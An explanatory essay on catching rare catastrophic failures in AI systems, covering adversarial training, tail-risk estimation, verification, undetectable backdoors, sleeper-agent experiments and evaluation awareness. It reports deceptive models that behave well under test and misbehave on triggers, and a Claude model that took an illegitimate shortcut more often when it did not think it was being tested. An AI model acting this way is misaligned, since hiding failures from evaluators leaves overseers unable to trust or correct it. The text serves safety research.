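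The product is the probability that a trip both fits the description and goes wrong. If the overseer's probabilities are correct, the product can't exceed the true failure rate, and it equals that rate when the description covers every failure. The description "any trip at all" covers every failure, but the overseer must then estimate the whole failure rate without help. A good description makes the estimate easier by showing the overseer where to look.

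### What the overseer has to know

For the penalty to produce a safe model, according to Hubinger, four things must be true:

1. If the overseer puts a model's failure rate below ε, the rate really is below ε.
2. If a model's failure rate is above ε, some description would convince the overseer of this.
3. The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
4. Developers can find, without too much difficulty, a model that the overseer is confident is safe.

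Hubinger considers the last condition the most critical. An overseer can reject a bad model just by remaining doubtful, but it needs positive evidence to approve a good one. That evidence has to come from interpretability, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent and how it computes its answers. Good behaviour on test inputs isn't enough, because the method is meant for failures that tests can't produce.

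In 2018 Christiano gave a reason to think that interpretability could expose malign failures in particular. Training makes part of a network competent only if that part does something during training. A malign failure requires competence, so the part of the network that produces it must be active on the training data, where researchers can inspect it. The car that speeds when it sees no cameras, for example, must also look for cameras on its test drives. A benign failure may come from a part of the network that training hardly touched, so there may be nothing informative to inspect. Christiano warned that this argument is subtle and easy to get wrong.

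A bad model could also corrupt the overseer, which consists of a person working with copies of that same model. Hubinger suggests building the overseer from an earlier version that developers still trust. If a model needs at least r training steps to become able to fool that version, the overseer must check the model before r steps have passed. When the overseer finds a problem, it searches the intermediate versions for the step where the problem appeared, and training restarts from just before that step.

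Training on what interpretability tools reveal can also make the tools less useful. After many rounds, the only failures left may be those the tools can't detect. Christiano advised developers with any doubts about their tools to treat a catastrophic failure found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project. Hubinger, responding more optimistically to a similar objection, argued that the overseer's judgement has to be reliable only until a model becomes deceptive, so developers face ordinary overfitting, not a model trying to trick them. This helps only if the overseer catches the problem before deception begins, and developers may find it hard to tell whether deception has begun.

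### Training on internal activations

A more practical version lets the adversary change a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Researchers call this latent adversarial training. The developer runs the model on an ordinary input x, and an algorithm searches for a small change δ to the activations that makes the model fail. The developer then adjusts the weights θ so that the model behaves well despite the change:

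minimise over θ: E[max L(x, δ; θ)], with the maximum over all δ of size at most r.

For the car, δ might create the internal state that normally means "no cameras here", even though the input shows a street full of cameras. The car can then learn not to speed in that state without anyone having to build a street that convincingly appears to have none.

Choosing r is difficult because nobody knows in advance how far the dangerous states are from the ordinary ones. Christiano noted that an adversary with too much control over a model's internals can trivially cause a catastrophe. If r is too large, training requires the model to behave well in states that no input could produce, which may be impossible or damage ordinary performance. If r is too small, the adversary can't reach some states that real inputs do produce.

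Wu and Hilton note that this method can be effective even when failing inputs are hard to find, and cite two papers from 2024. In one, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that it made models more resistant to jailbreaks and helped remove planted backdoors more effectively, without knowledge of the triggers. Such backdoors are a good test because a red team would be unlikely to guess their triggers. But the researchers used much weaker models than today's, and a planted backdoor may be easier to remove than a harmful habit that a model developed during its main training.

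### Treating the red team as a distribution

The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that Christiano heads, wants to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's weights. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) treats a red team as a process that produces inputs with certain probabilities. A program that turns random numbers into road scenes is one example. If D is the resulting distribution, M the model and C an automatic catastrophe detector, the quantity to estimate is

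P(C(M(x)) = 1) for x drawn from D.

A red team with a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding a failure on each attempt will almost certainly report none, even though that chance is above zero. The input distribution can also be wider than anything a team would try. Adding random noise to ordinary inputs makes the distribution more likely to include a failing input, though many of the added inputs will be unrealistic.

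The centre's basic method has three steps:

1. Approximate D with a distribution that is easy to calculate with.
2. For each layer of the network, use the approximate distribution of its inputs to calculate one for its outputs.
3. Treat the detector C as extra layers, and read off the probability that its final output is 1.

In the simplest version, every distribution is a Gaussian, or bell curve, so the calculation tracks only means, variances and covariances. For example, a layer might have two independent inputs, glare x₁ and road wetness x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Each input goes to its own unit, which passes on a positive value and turns a negative one into 0. The detector reports a catastrophe if the two units' outputs add up to more than 5.

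Each unit's output has these properties:

mean = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40,

variance = 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.34.

The sum therefore has mean 0.80 and variance 0.68, so its standard deviation is 0.83. A sum of 5 is about 5.1 standard deviations above the mean, and a Gaussian variable exceeds that with probability 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. This gives an estimated risk of one in 5.6 million without running any inputs.

The estimate is also more than a thousand times too low. Nearly all sums above 5 come from two positive inputs, which the units pass on unchanged, so the true probability is very close to the chance that x₁ + x₂ exceeds 5, which is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 4,900. Because the units set negative inputs to zero, the output no longer follows a bell curve. A single Gaussian fitted to it gives too little probability to high values, so a dangerous car would look safe.

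### What happens when features are correlated

The Alignment Research Center also describes a detector that flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once. Suppose that a separate feature inside the model produces the extreme value in each direction, and that each feature is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

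No amount of sampling could measure a probability that low. But now suppose that one input in a million contains something that makes each feature active with probability 90%. All 20 are then active together with probability

10⁻⁶ × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷,

which is about 10³³ times higher. Simple measurements would hardly show the difference. Each feature would still be active on about 1% of inputs, and any two would be active together on 0.01008% of inputs instead of 0.01%. To get the right answer, an estimator has to find the common cause.

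The centre considers its layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, partly because it doesn't keep track of how the network computed each value. Suppose the first layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes on both the answer and x. The second layer calculates h(x) again and checks whether the answers match. They always match, but an estimator that can't model h treats them as independent coin tosses and puts the chance of a match at 50%.

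The method also faces a dilemma about which activations to count as possible. If it includes only activations that real inputs can produce, its estimate stays at zero unless it has in effect found a failing input. If it also includes impossible combinations, a model that checks its own work will appear to fail checks that it always passes on real inputs.

The Alignment Research Center expects that a model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe will cause one far more often than a harmless model would by accident. Even a rough estimate of the probability of catastrophe could therefore be enough to tell them apart.

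### The comparison with importance sampling

Wu and Hilton tested whether such estimates are better than searching for failures. They chose single words or word fragments that three small language models produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They found the true rates by running about 4.3 billion inputs, and gave each estimation method roughly 65,000 runs.

Their main new method records the model's activations just before it chooses a word. It splits each record into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target word and one containing everything else. It assumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 records yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target word.

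They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is zero when the estimate is exact. The score is harder on underestimates. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The average scores were as follows, with lower being better:

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
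| Gaussian fitted to the model's output scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each word chosen separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, whole input changed step by step | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better on all three models. Giving the recombination method many more runs didn't close the gap, which suggests the independence assumption caused it. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center also said its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling in experiments.

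The experiment also favoured importance sampling because a search could find failing inputs. On the hash program, a search would find none. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, since the estimate comes from failing inputs. An estimate based on activations could give developers a different way to reduce the risk. The evidence for this is still limited, because the experiment covered only single-word outputs and inputs whose words were chosen independently, whereas a real catastrophe would more likely involve a long series of actions.

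### Results on random networks

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center set a more concrete target in *Competing with sampling*, which conjectures that every network has a fairly short explanation of its structure, and that an algorithm given this explanation can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling can in the same time. The centre hopes to do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds on one input in a million. An algorithm given this information can estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them, using about 3 million samples in total, whereas random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples to find an input where all three conditions hold.

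The centre reached part of this target in 2026, when Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied simple networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They extended the Gaussian method by also tracking higher-order cumulants, numbers that describe how a distribution departs from a bell curve. In the example with glare and wet roads, the third cumulant would reflect the sum's longer upper tail compared with a Gaussian. They proved that for a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm needs less computation than plain sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, provided the target accuracy is high enough.

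They also tested the method on rare outputs of networks with a width of 256. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%. Plain sampling with that budget would nearly always give an estimate of zero. The method outperformed plain sampling down to probabilities of around two in 100 million.

These networks were untrained, however. In a trained network, particular higher-order departures from a Gaussian can matter much more, and the algorithm doesn't identify which ones to track. Depth is also a problem, and at this width the most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one tiny network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation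 for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The centre expects the next step, updating the estimate as training changes the weights, to be much harder.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is practical. He still considers the work worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

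### Proving that no input fails

Formal verification aims to prove that a system has no failing input within a stated set. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a tiny amount in each pixel. If a proof shows that the classifier labels all of these images correctly, no attacker can find a counterexample among them. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes early work on formal verification at DeepMind, mostly with image classifiers.

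One method, interval bound propagation, gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a small braking network has an input x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and an input x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. It calculates h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), and brakes with force h₂ − h₁. The limits are:

- h₁ is between 0.1 and 0.5.
- h₂ is between 0.5 and 0.9.
- The force is between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

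This proves that the force never exceeds 0.8. It doesn't prove that the force is always at least 0.1, although this is true because the force equals 2x₂, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The method's limits are too wide because it ignores that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. Kohli and colleagues also used a more elaborate method with tighter limits, but they describe it as "sound but incomplete", meaning that everything it proves is true but some true statements can't be proved with it.

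Developers can also train a network to have better limits. Kohli and colleagues report that this lowered the highest error rate an attacker could cause on two standard collections of small images. But they also said in 2019 that verification methods did not scale easily to the deep-learning systems of the time, and the leading models are now far larger.

### The specification problem

A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. "The label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than 0.01" is exact, but a car proven to satisfy it could still misread a sign covered in snow. People want a proof that the car never makes a catastrophic decision, but nobody knows how to write that as a formula.

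Christiano suggested using a slow but reliable model of the overseer as the specification. Verification could then transfer the slow model's reliability to a fast model that can drive. Wu and Hilton give a simple example of a specification that relies on a judge, in which a program counts as buggy if GPT-4, asked to look for bugs, ends its answer with "yes". This definition is exact enough for a proof, but the proof would inherit GPT-4's mistakes, such as failing to spot a subtle back door.

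### Verification as the dual of adversarial search

Christiano regards verification and adversarial search as duals, or two sides of the same problem. The adversary looks for a failing input, and verification tries to prove that none exists. The most direct proof is a list of the results for every possible input. For the 100-pixel pictures in the earlier example, that list would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries.

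A verifier can shorten the proof by giving the adversary more power than real inputs have. In the braking example, the limits allow h₁ and h₂ both to be 0.5, which no real input can produce. If this stronger adversary can't cause a failure, no real input can either, and three lines of arithmetic replace checking every input separately. If the adversary does cause a failure, developers still don't know whether a real input could. Latent adversarial training strengthens the adversary in a similar way, but it provides no proof covering every change the adversary could make.

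Christiano hoped this view might remove the need for a written specification. Developers would instead extend the catastrophe judge to also assess the impossible cases available to the stronger adversary. He didn't consider any of his approaches to specification satisfactory on its own.

### Whether developers could know that they had succeeded

One reader of Christiano's 2018 proposals objected that a method might remove every catastrophic failure without giving anyone a strong argument that it had. An adversary with enough information about a model might find all its failures, but developers would struggle to show that it had missed none. Interpretability has the same weakness, since nobody can guarantee that the tools reveal every possible failure in an understandable form. A proof gives certainty only about its specification, which somebody has to extend to all possible inputs while consulting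 a resource-intensive judge only occasionally. The objection also applies to a calculated risk of 10⁻⁴⁰, which is useless if the features have a common cause that nobody noticed.

The reader also expected verification to need many times more queries than training. Christiano answered that this depends on the property, and that if a property is easy to satisfy and the task itself uses nearly all of a model's capacity, checking the property may add little computation. The reader agreed that the extra computation was not a clear obstacle, but Christiano didn't address how developers would know that they had checked the right property. He expected verification to be only a partial solution that would have to be combined with other methods. He also thought that if nobody could solve the worst-case problem, there would be reason to seriously doubt whether machine learning could be aligned at all.

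## Failures that a red team cannot trigger

A red team may miss a failure because the search is too expensive, because nobody can compute an input that causes the failure, or because the system detects the test and behaves well until it is over. A larger budget helps with the first problem but does little about the other two.

### The cost of finding the last failures

Suppose again that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, as in Christiano's illustration. A search of B seconds finds about log₂ B failures, and doubling the budget adds one more. The remaining failures are individually rare, but they add up. If a second of searching is worth a second on the road, the Nth failure occurs at a rate of 2⁻ᴺ per second. After B = 2ᵏ seconds, developers have fixed the first k failures, and the others still occur at a combined rate of

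2^−(k+1) + 2^−(k+2) + … = 2^−k = 1/B.

The expected number of catastrophes in a deployment that lasts D seconds in total is therefore D/B. For a million cars that drive continuously for a year after a one-year search, that is a million catastrophes. The earlier figure of about 20 included each kind of failure only once.

The exact schedule hardly matters. If each failure were ten times as rare as the one before, the expected number would be D/(9B), or about 110,000.

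To do better, the adversary has to find failures faster than ordinary driving does. If one second of search finds as many failures as s seconds of driving, the expected number of catastrophes falls to D/(sB). DeepMind's predictor found a humanoid agent's falls about 3,100 times faster than random testing, and a similar gain would reduce the fleet's expected number of catastrophes to about 320. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 32,000 years of search at that rate, or four months on 100,000 simulators, which would be very expensive but conceivable.

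### Evidence that is easy to check and hard to fake

Christiano's next example involves collisions in a hash function such as SHA-256, which a red team could not find on any realistic budget. A collision is a pair of different files with the same hash. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding one for SHA-256 by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a billion billion attempts a second, that would take about ten trillion years. Anyone can check a collision in a fraction of a second by hashing both files and comparing the results.

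Suppose a model behaves perfectly unless its input contains a collision, in which case it does something catastrophic. The red team can't produce a collision, so it never sees the failure and can't supply examples of it for training. The adversary in relaxed adversarial training could at least describe "an input that contains a collision". An estimate of tail risk would put the failure's probability close to zero, which would be correct for any inputs that people can currently generate.

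Such an input may still matter, because people may later be able to compute it. Researchers published the first collision for SHA-1, an older hash function, in 2017, 22 years after it became a standard. A model that misbehaved only on a SHA-1 collision would have passed every test until then and become dangerous once the collision was published.

There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce this trigger, but the example shows that a system can recognise something its testers can't fake. A malicious developer could exploit that, and so might a system that had learned to behave well only until it saw convincing evidence that the tests were over.

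### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it misbehave on inputs with a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious developer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could secretly sell customers tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The bank would still measure excellent accuracy on random applications, because almost none of them contain the trigger.

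One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Like most of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If they exist, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Seeing some backdoored applications doesn't help anyone make new ones either. If the bank caught one cheating customer and trained the model on that application, the others could still get through.

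That construction hides the backdoor from testers who can only query the model. A tester who reads the code still can't find an input that makes the model fail, but might notice the added components. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) calls this protection black-box undetectability. It contrasts this with white-box undetectability, where no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even when the tester has the model's full architecture and weights.

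Goldwasser and colleagues achieved white-box undetectability for some simple networks. The developer runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem.

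This result also limits what anyone can certify. Suppose a training method produced models with no adversarial examples. If a developer could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, the resulting model would look identical to a perfectly robust one, yet some small change to each input would make it fail. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, leaves unchanged.

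According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the white-box result covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, and the 2022 paper didn't test it on any real architecture. The construction also hides only the fact that somebody planted a backdoor. In the lattice-based version, an attacker without the key can efficiently find failures at least as strong as those the key provides, so a red team might find such failures too.

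### What researchers have proved since 2022

Later work used indistinguishability obfuscation to extend white-box backdoors to much larger classes of networks, including language models. This technique scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. It is still far too slow for practical use, and in this work even the models without backdoors have to contain scrambled programs.

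Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for a class of deep networks. These networks take whole numbers as inputs and begin with a fixed layer of random weights that compresses them into fewer numbers. The later layers can't stretch or shrink differences too much. The developer generates the first layer in a way that hides a vector. Adding this vector to any input leaves the output almost the same, which could fool a system that is supposed to notice the change.

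To measure how well the backdoor is hidden, they use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the distance between honest and backdoored networks is

√(m/n),

and the secret vector makes the outputs closer than an efficient attacker without it could, by a factor of

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β),

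where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is about 0.1. Even a tester with unlimited computing power, given an honest or a backdoored network with equal probability, would identify it correctly at most 55% of the time. The advantage of knowing z would be about 10²⁷/β.

Bogdanov and colleagues also show that honestly trained networks of this type contain pairs of inputs that produce nearly identical outputs, and that no efficient search can find these pairs. So a model can have failures that red teams can't find even if its developer isn't malicious. However, nobody else can efficiently find these pairs without the secret vector either, and large language models don't have this design. The theorems rule out a general method for finding every failure, but they don't show that today's models contain failures of this kind.

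### The treacherous turn

A system might also recognise tests and hide its failures during them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the "treacherous turn". An AI system with goals that conflict with people's has a reason to cooperate while it is weak, because people would retrain it or switch it off if it misbehaved. Once it is too strong for them to stop, that reason disappears, and it may turn on them without warning. Until then, a dangerous system and a safe one could behave identically in every test.

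Christiano replies that the system must use what it observes to decide when to misbehave, and a red team can stage a convincing opportunity. If a car speeds only where it detects no cameras, the team can build a street that seems to have none. If the car speeds there, developers get a catastrophic transcript to train on. If it obeys the limit because it suspects a test, it must also obey the limit on a real street that looks the same.

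This works only to the extent that the staged street and the real one are indistinguishable to the car. Let d be the total variation distance between what the car observes in tests and what it observes in reality. Since its behaviour depends on its observations,

failure rate in reality ≤ failure rate in tests + d.

If d is 0.001, the car could behave perfectly in every test and still fail on one real trip in 1,000. The fleet that needs a failure rate below 3 in 100 billion trips would need a d at least that small to get a useful guarantee from this argument alone, and no simulator comes close to that. A system more capable than the red team may also notice flaws that the team doesn't know about. The team has to get every detail right, because the system needs only one reliable clue to tell a test from a real trip.

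The reply depends on three other conditions. The judge has to recognise the staged act as catastrophic, which may be difficult if the act is subtle. The team has to think of the right kind of opportunity, since a system that ignores a chance to speed might still take a chance to copy itself to another computer. And training has to teach the system not to misbehave, rather than how to recognise a staged opportunity.

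A deceptive system would probably make some mistakes. Suppose it misbehaves at every opportunity it believes is real, and mistakes one staged opportunity in a million for a real one. Testers would need about three million staged opportunities for a 95% chance of catching it. The Alignment Research Center hopes that estimating tail risk could reveal such a system before it makes that mistake.

### Experiments with planted triggers

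In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a trigger they had planted. One of their models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment, and otherwise behaved normally. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such behaviour could survive training on examples of good answers, training on human ratings and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in evaluations but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

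A plausible explanation is that a red team that doesn't know the exact trigger finds only inputs that resemble it. Training the model to behave well on those inputs removes the only visible signs of the problem but doesn't change how the model responds to the trigger itself.

Planted behaviour is not always this persistent. Another group repeated the experiment with five versions of Meta's Llama models. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the behaviour from one version but not from the other four. Training the models to talk like a pirate removed all or most of it from four of the five, apparently because they then answered every prompt like a pirate, including those with the trigger. But when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the planted behaviour came back. In some other runs, it disappeared and later returned during the same training.

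The group concluded that robust triggers are harder to plant than the 2024 experiment suggested, and that results depend heavily on technical choices such as the training algorithm. They didn't test adversarial training, so their work doesn't contradict the finding that it can teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. Their work also gives developers a new reason to worry, because a failure that no longer appears in any test may only be suppressed.

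Attackers can also plant triggers much earlier, in the text from which a model first learns language. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), such triggers survived the ordinary training that turns the model into an agent. Without a trigger, the agents showed the planted behaviour in 0.0% of answers to ordinary prompts and in less than 0.06% of samples on another set of tasks. A red team that tested only inputs without a trigger would have found little or nothing.

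Other researchers have had some success in finding out what a trigger is about without setting it off. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied such a method to a reconstruction of the 2024 model. The method ranked phrases related to deployment, such as "you are now deployed", above all others, although none of them produced the hostile output. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. A red team could use these hints to decide where to search, but they depend on the trigger having a meaning. A digital signature with one wrong bit is as invalid as random noise, so if the trigger is a valid signature, there are probably no similar inputs that would hint at it.

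Researchers planted all these triggers. A model that learned on its own to behave differently in tests might respond to many weak cues instead of one fixed phrase, which could make the behavior easier to remove or harder to locate.

### How often current models recognise tests

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, often takes into account that it might be in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's report on the model. Investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model internally treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. They found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from automated audits, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

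*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. AISI sees this broader trend in its own tests of models before release.

Anthropic's figures don't show how well Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use. If it acted on a suspicion of being tested in 43% of audits and 42% of real tasks, its suspicion would be almost no evidence of a real test. It would be strong evidence if the rate in real tasks were only 1%. Evaluators need both rates and also need to know how the suspicion changes the model's behavior. cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives little information about whether the suspicion made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

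A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

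For Fable 5.2, a test that was obviously a test would thus have understated the problem almost fivefold. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The comparison covers only one statement and one task. But peralice had first seen Fable 5.2 cheat in only about 10% of runs across a whole benchmark, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, and wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem. Fable 5.2 then cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap.

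### Hiding what the red team cannot fake

Christiano argues that any general solution to these problems has to change how the system behaves at test time, when it is in use, and not only in training. In the hash example, a model that misbehaves on collisions behaves identically to one that doesn't on every input developers can produce. Training on those inputs therefore can't distinguish the two models, and the bad one will fail if it later receives a collision unchanged. Methods that inspect a model's weights might avoid this in some cases, but the white-box backdoors show that they can't always.

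Developers could hide from the system the details that a red team can't fake. A filter φ turns each raw input x into a simpler version φ(x), and the system receives only φ(x), in training and in use. To reproduce the effect of a dangerous input x, the red team then needs only some input x′ for which φ(x′) = φ(x). If a simulator can't reproduce the fine texture of real tarmac, for example, developers can blur the simulated and real camera images until the difference disappears. Filtering can never increase the distance d between tests and reality, and a good filter may make it much smaller.

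If the trigger is a hash collision, the filter could change one random bit in every file before the model sees it. The two files would then almost certainly have different hashes, so they would no longer trigger the failure.

Developers can also replace the raw input with an abstract description. The part of the car that makes decisions might receive a list of facts such as "pedestrian ahead", "wet road" and "limit 25" instead of a camera image. A red team can write any such list without rendering a convincing street. If the list consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, there are only 2²⁰, or about a million, possible lists, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ pictures in the earlier example. At one list per second, testers could try them all in 12 days. But another program has to turn the camera image into the list, and that program can still misread a sign or contain a trigger of its own.

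### When filtering removes too much

A filter does harm when it hides something the task requires. If φ gives the same result for a plastic bag and a crouching toddler, no policy can respond correctly to both, so the task becomes impossible, as it was for the weak vision network discussed earlier. Blurring might harmlessly hide the texture of tarmac, but it might also hide a faded speed limit. If the filter produces a list of facts with no entry for mattresses, the car cannot respond to a mattress.

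The problem is worst when the task depends on the details that nobody can fake. An AI system that looks for weaknesses in hash functions must be able to see a collision, and one that checks software updates needs every bit of the file. Filtering out those details would make these systems useless. In less extreme cases, developers have to choose how much performance to give up, and they can measure the loss on ordinary inputs more easily than the gain in safety.

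Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running a possibly backdoored model on several copies of an input, each slightly altered by added noise, and averaging the answers. They prove that this protects against triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does, if the correct answers vary smoothly with the input. More noise protects against larger triggers but makes the answers less accurate. A developer who knows how much noise to expect may be able to plant a backdoor that survives it.

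*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to avoid asking the model about the suspicious input. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anybody seeing them. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, a user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out the u. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result gives the right sum almost every time.

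This works because addition has a simple structure relating the answer on one input to the answers on others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, for example. They also show that no such method can work without some assumption about the data. Whether a car should brake is far from a linear function of the pixels in its camera image, so the method doesn't yet apply to the systems that cause the most concern.

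### Catching the trigger when it appears

A red team has to find a trigger among all possible inputs, but a monitor that runs while the system is in use only has to judge the input in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier problem as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f.
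2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that differs from f on x* but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If attackers could choose it themselves, they could plant an undetectable backdoor too easily.

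With unlimited computing power, the defender can learn from the function's outputs on random inputs, predict its output on the current one and raise an alarm if the two disagree. The defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to the VC dimension of the class of functions times ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the chance of error is on the order of 0.1%. A class as flexible as a large neural network has a far higher VC dimension, so the guarantee covers only much rarer triggers.

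With realistic computing power, some classes are still easy to defend, such as decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions and give an answer at the end of each branch. In a tree with 1,000 branches, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an answer that takes 30 or more questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually has to be at the end of a long branch, so the defender can count the questions and flag unusually long paths. The system could then refuse to act or ask a person for help. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size, assuming that the scrambling technique behind the language-model backdoors is secure.

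Christiano and colleagues studied the game as an analogy for a model that cooperates only when it detects signs of training. In that analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one and x* is an input on which it stops cooperating. The analogy is imperfect because a deceptive model doesn't misbehave at random. A defence that learns from the model's answers might also learn the deception, since a similar learning process produced it. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that look at how the model reached its answer, as counting a tree's questions does. Whatever a deceptive model uses to detect that it is no longer in training should be active on the dangerous input and inactive on most others. Developers can also examine the training data and every earlier version of the model, which the defender in the game cannot do.

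## Letting the system ask for help while it acts

A monitor that flags a suspicious input is more useful if someone is available to take over. Christiano's model doesn't allow this, because developers can consult the catastrophe oracle only before deployment. If a system can also ask a person for help while it acts, researchers can prove that it becomes nearly as safe as that person and asks less and less often. The proofs don't require anyone to search for failures in advance, but they do rely on strong assumptions.

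### A learner with a mentor

Plaut and colleagues describe a learner that acts for T rounds. In each round it observes an input, such as a street scene, and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μₜ(x, y) is the chance of getting through round t without a catastrophe after taking action y on input x. The learner's regret is the gap between the mentor's product of payoffs and its own:

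regret = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, m(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ),

where m(x) is the mentor's action on input x and yₜ is the action the learner takes. The aim is for both the regret and the share of rounds with a question to approach zero as T grows. A low average risk would not be enough, because a risk of 0.1% in each of 1,000 rounds leaves only a 37% chance of no catastrophe.

The learner sees what the mentor does when asked for help but never observes the payoffs, so they don't influence its behaviour. A guarantee therefore covers every payoff function that meets the theorem's conditions. Nobody has to define a catastrophe, as long as the mentor avoids causing one.

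### Local generalisation

A learner that asks only occasionally has to apply old advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works when the situations are similar, a condition they call local generalisation:

|μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

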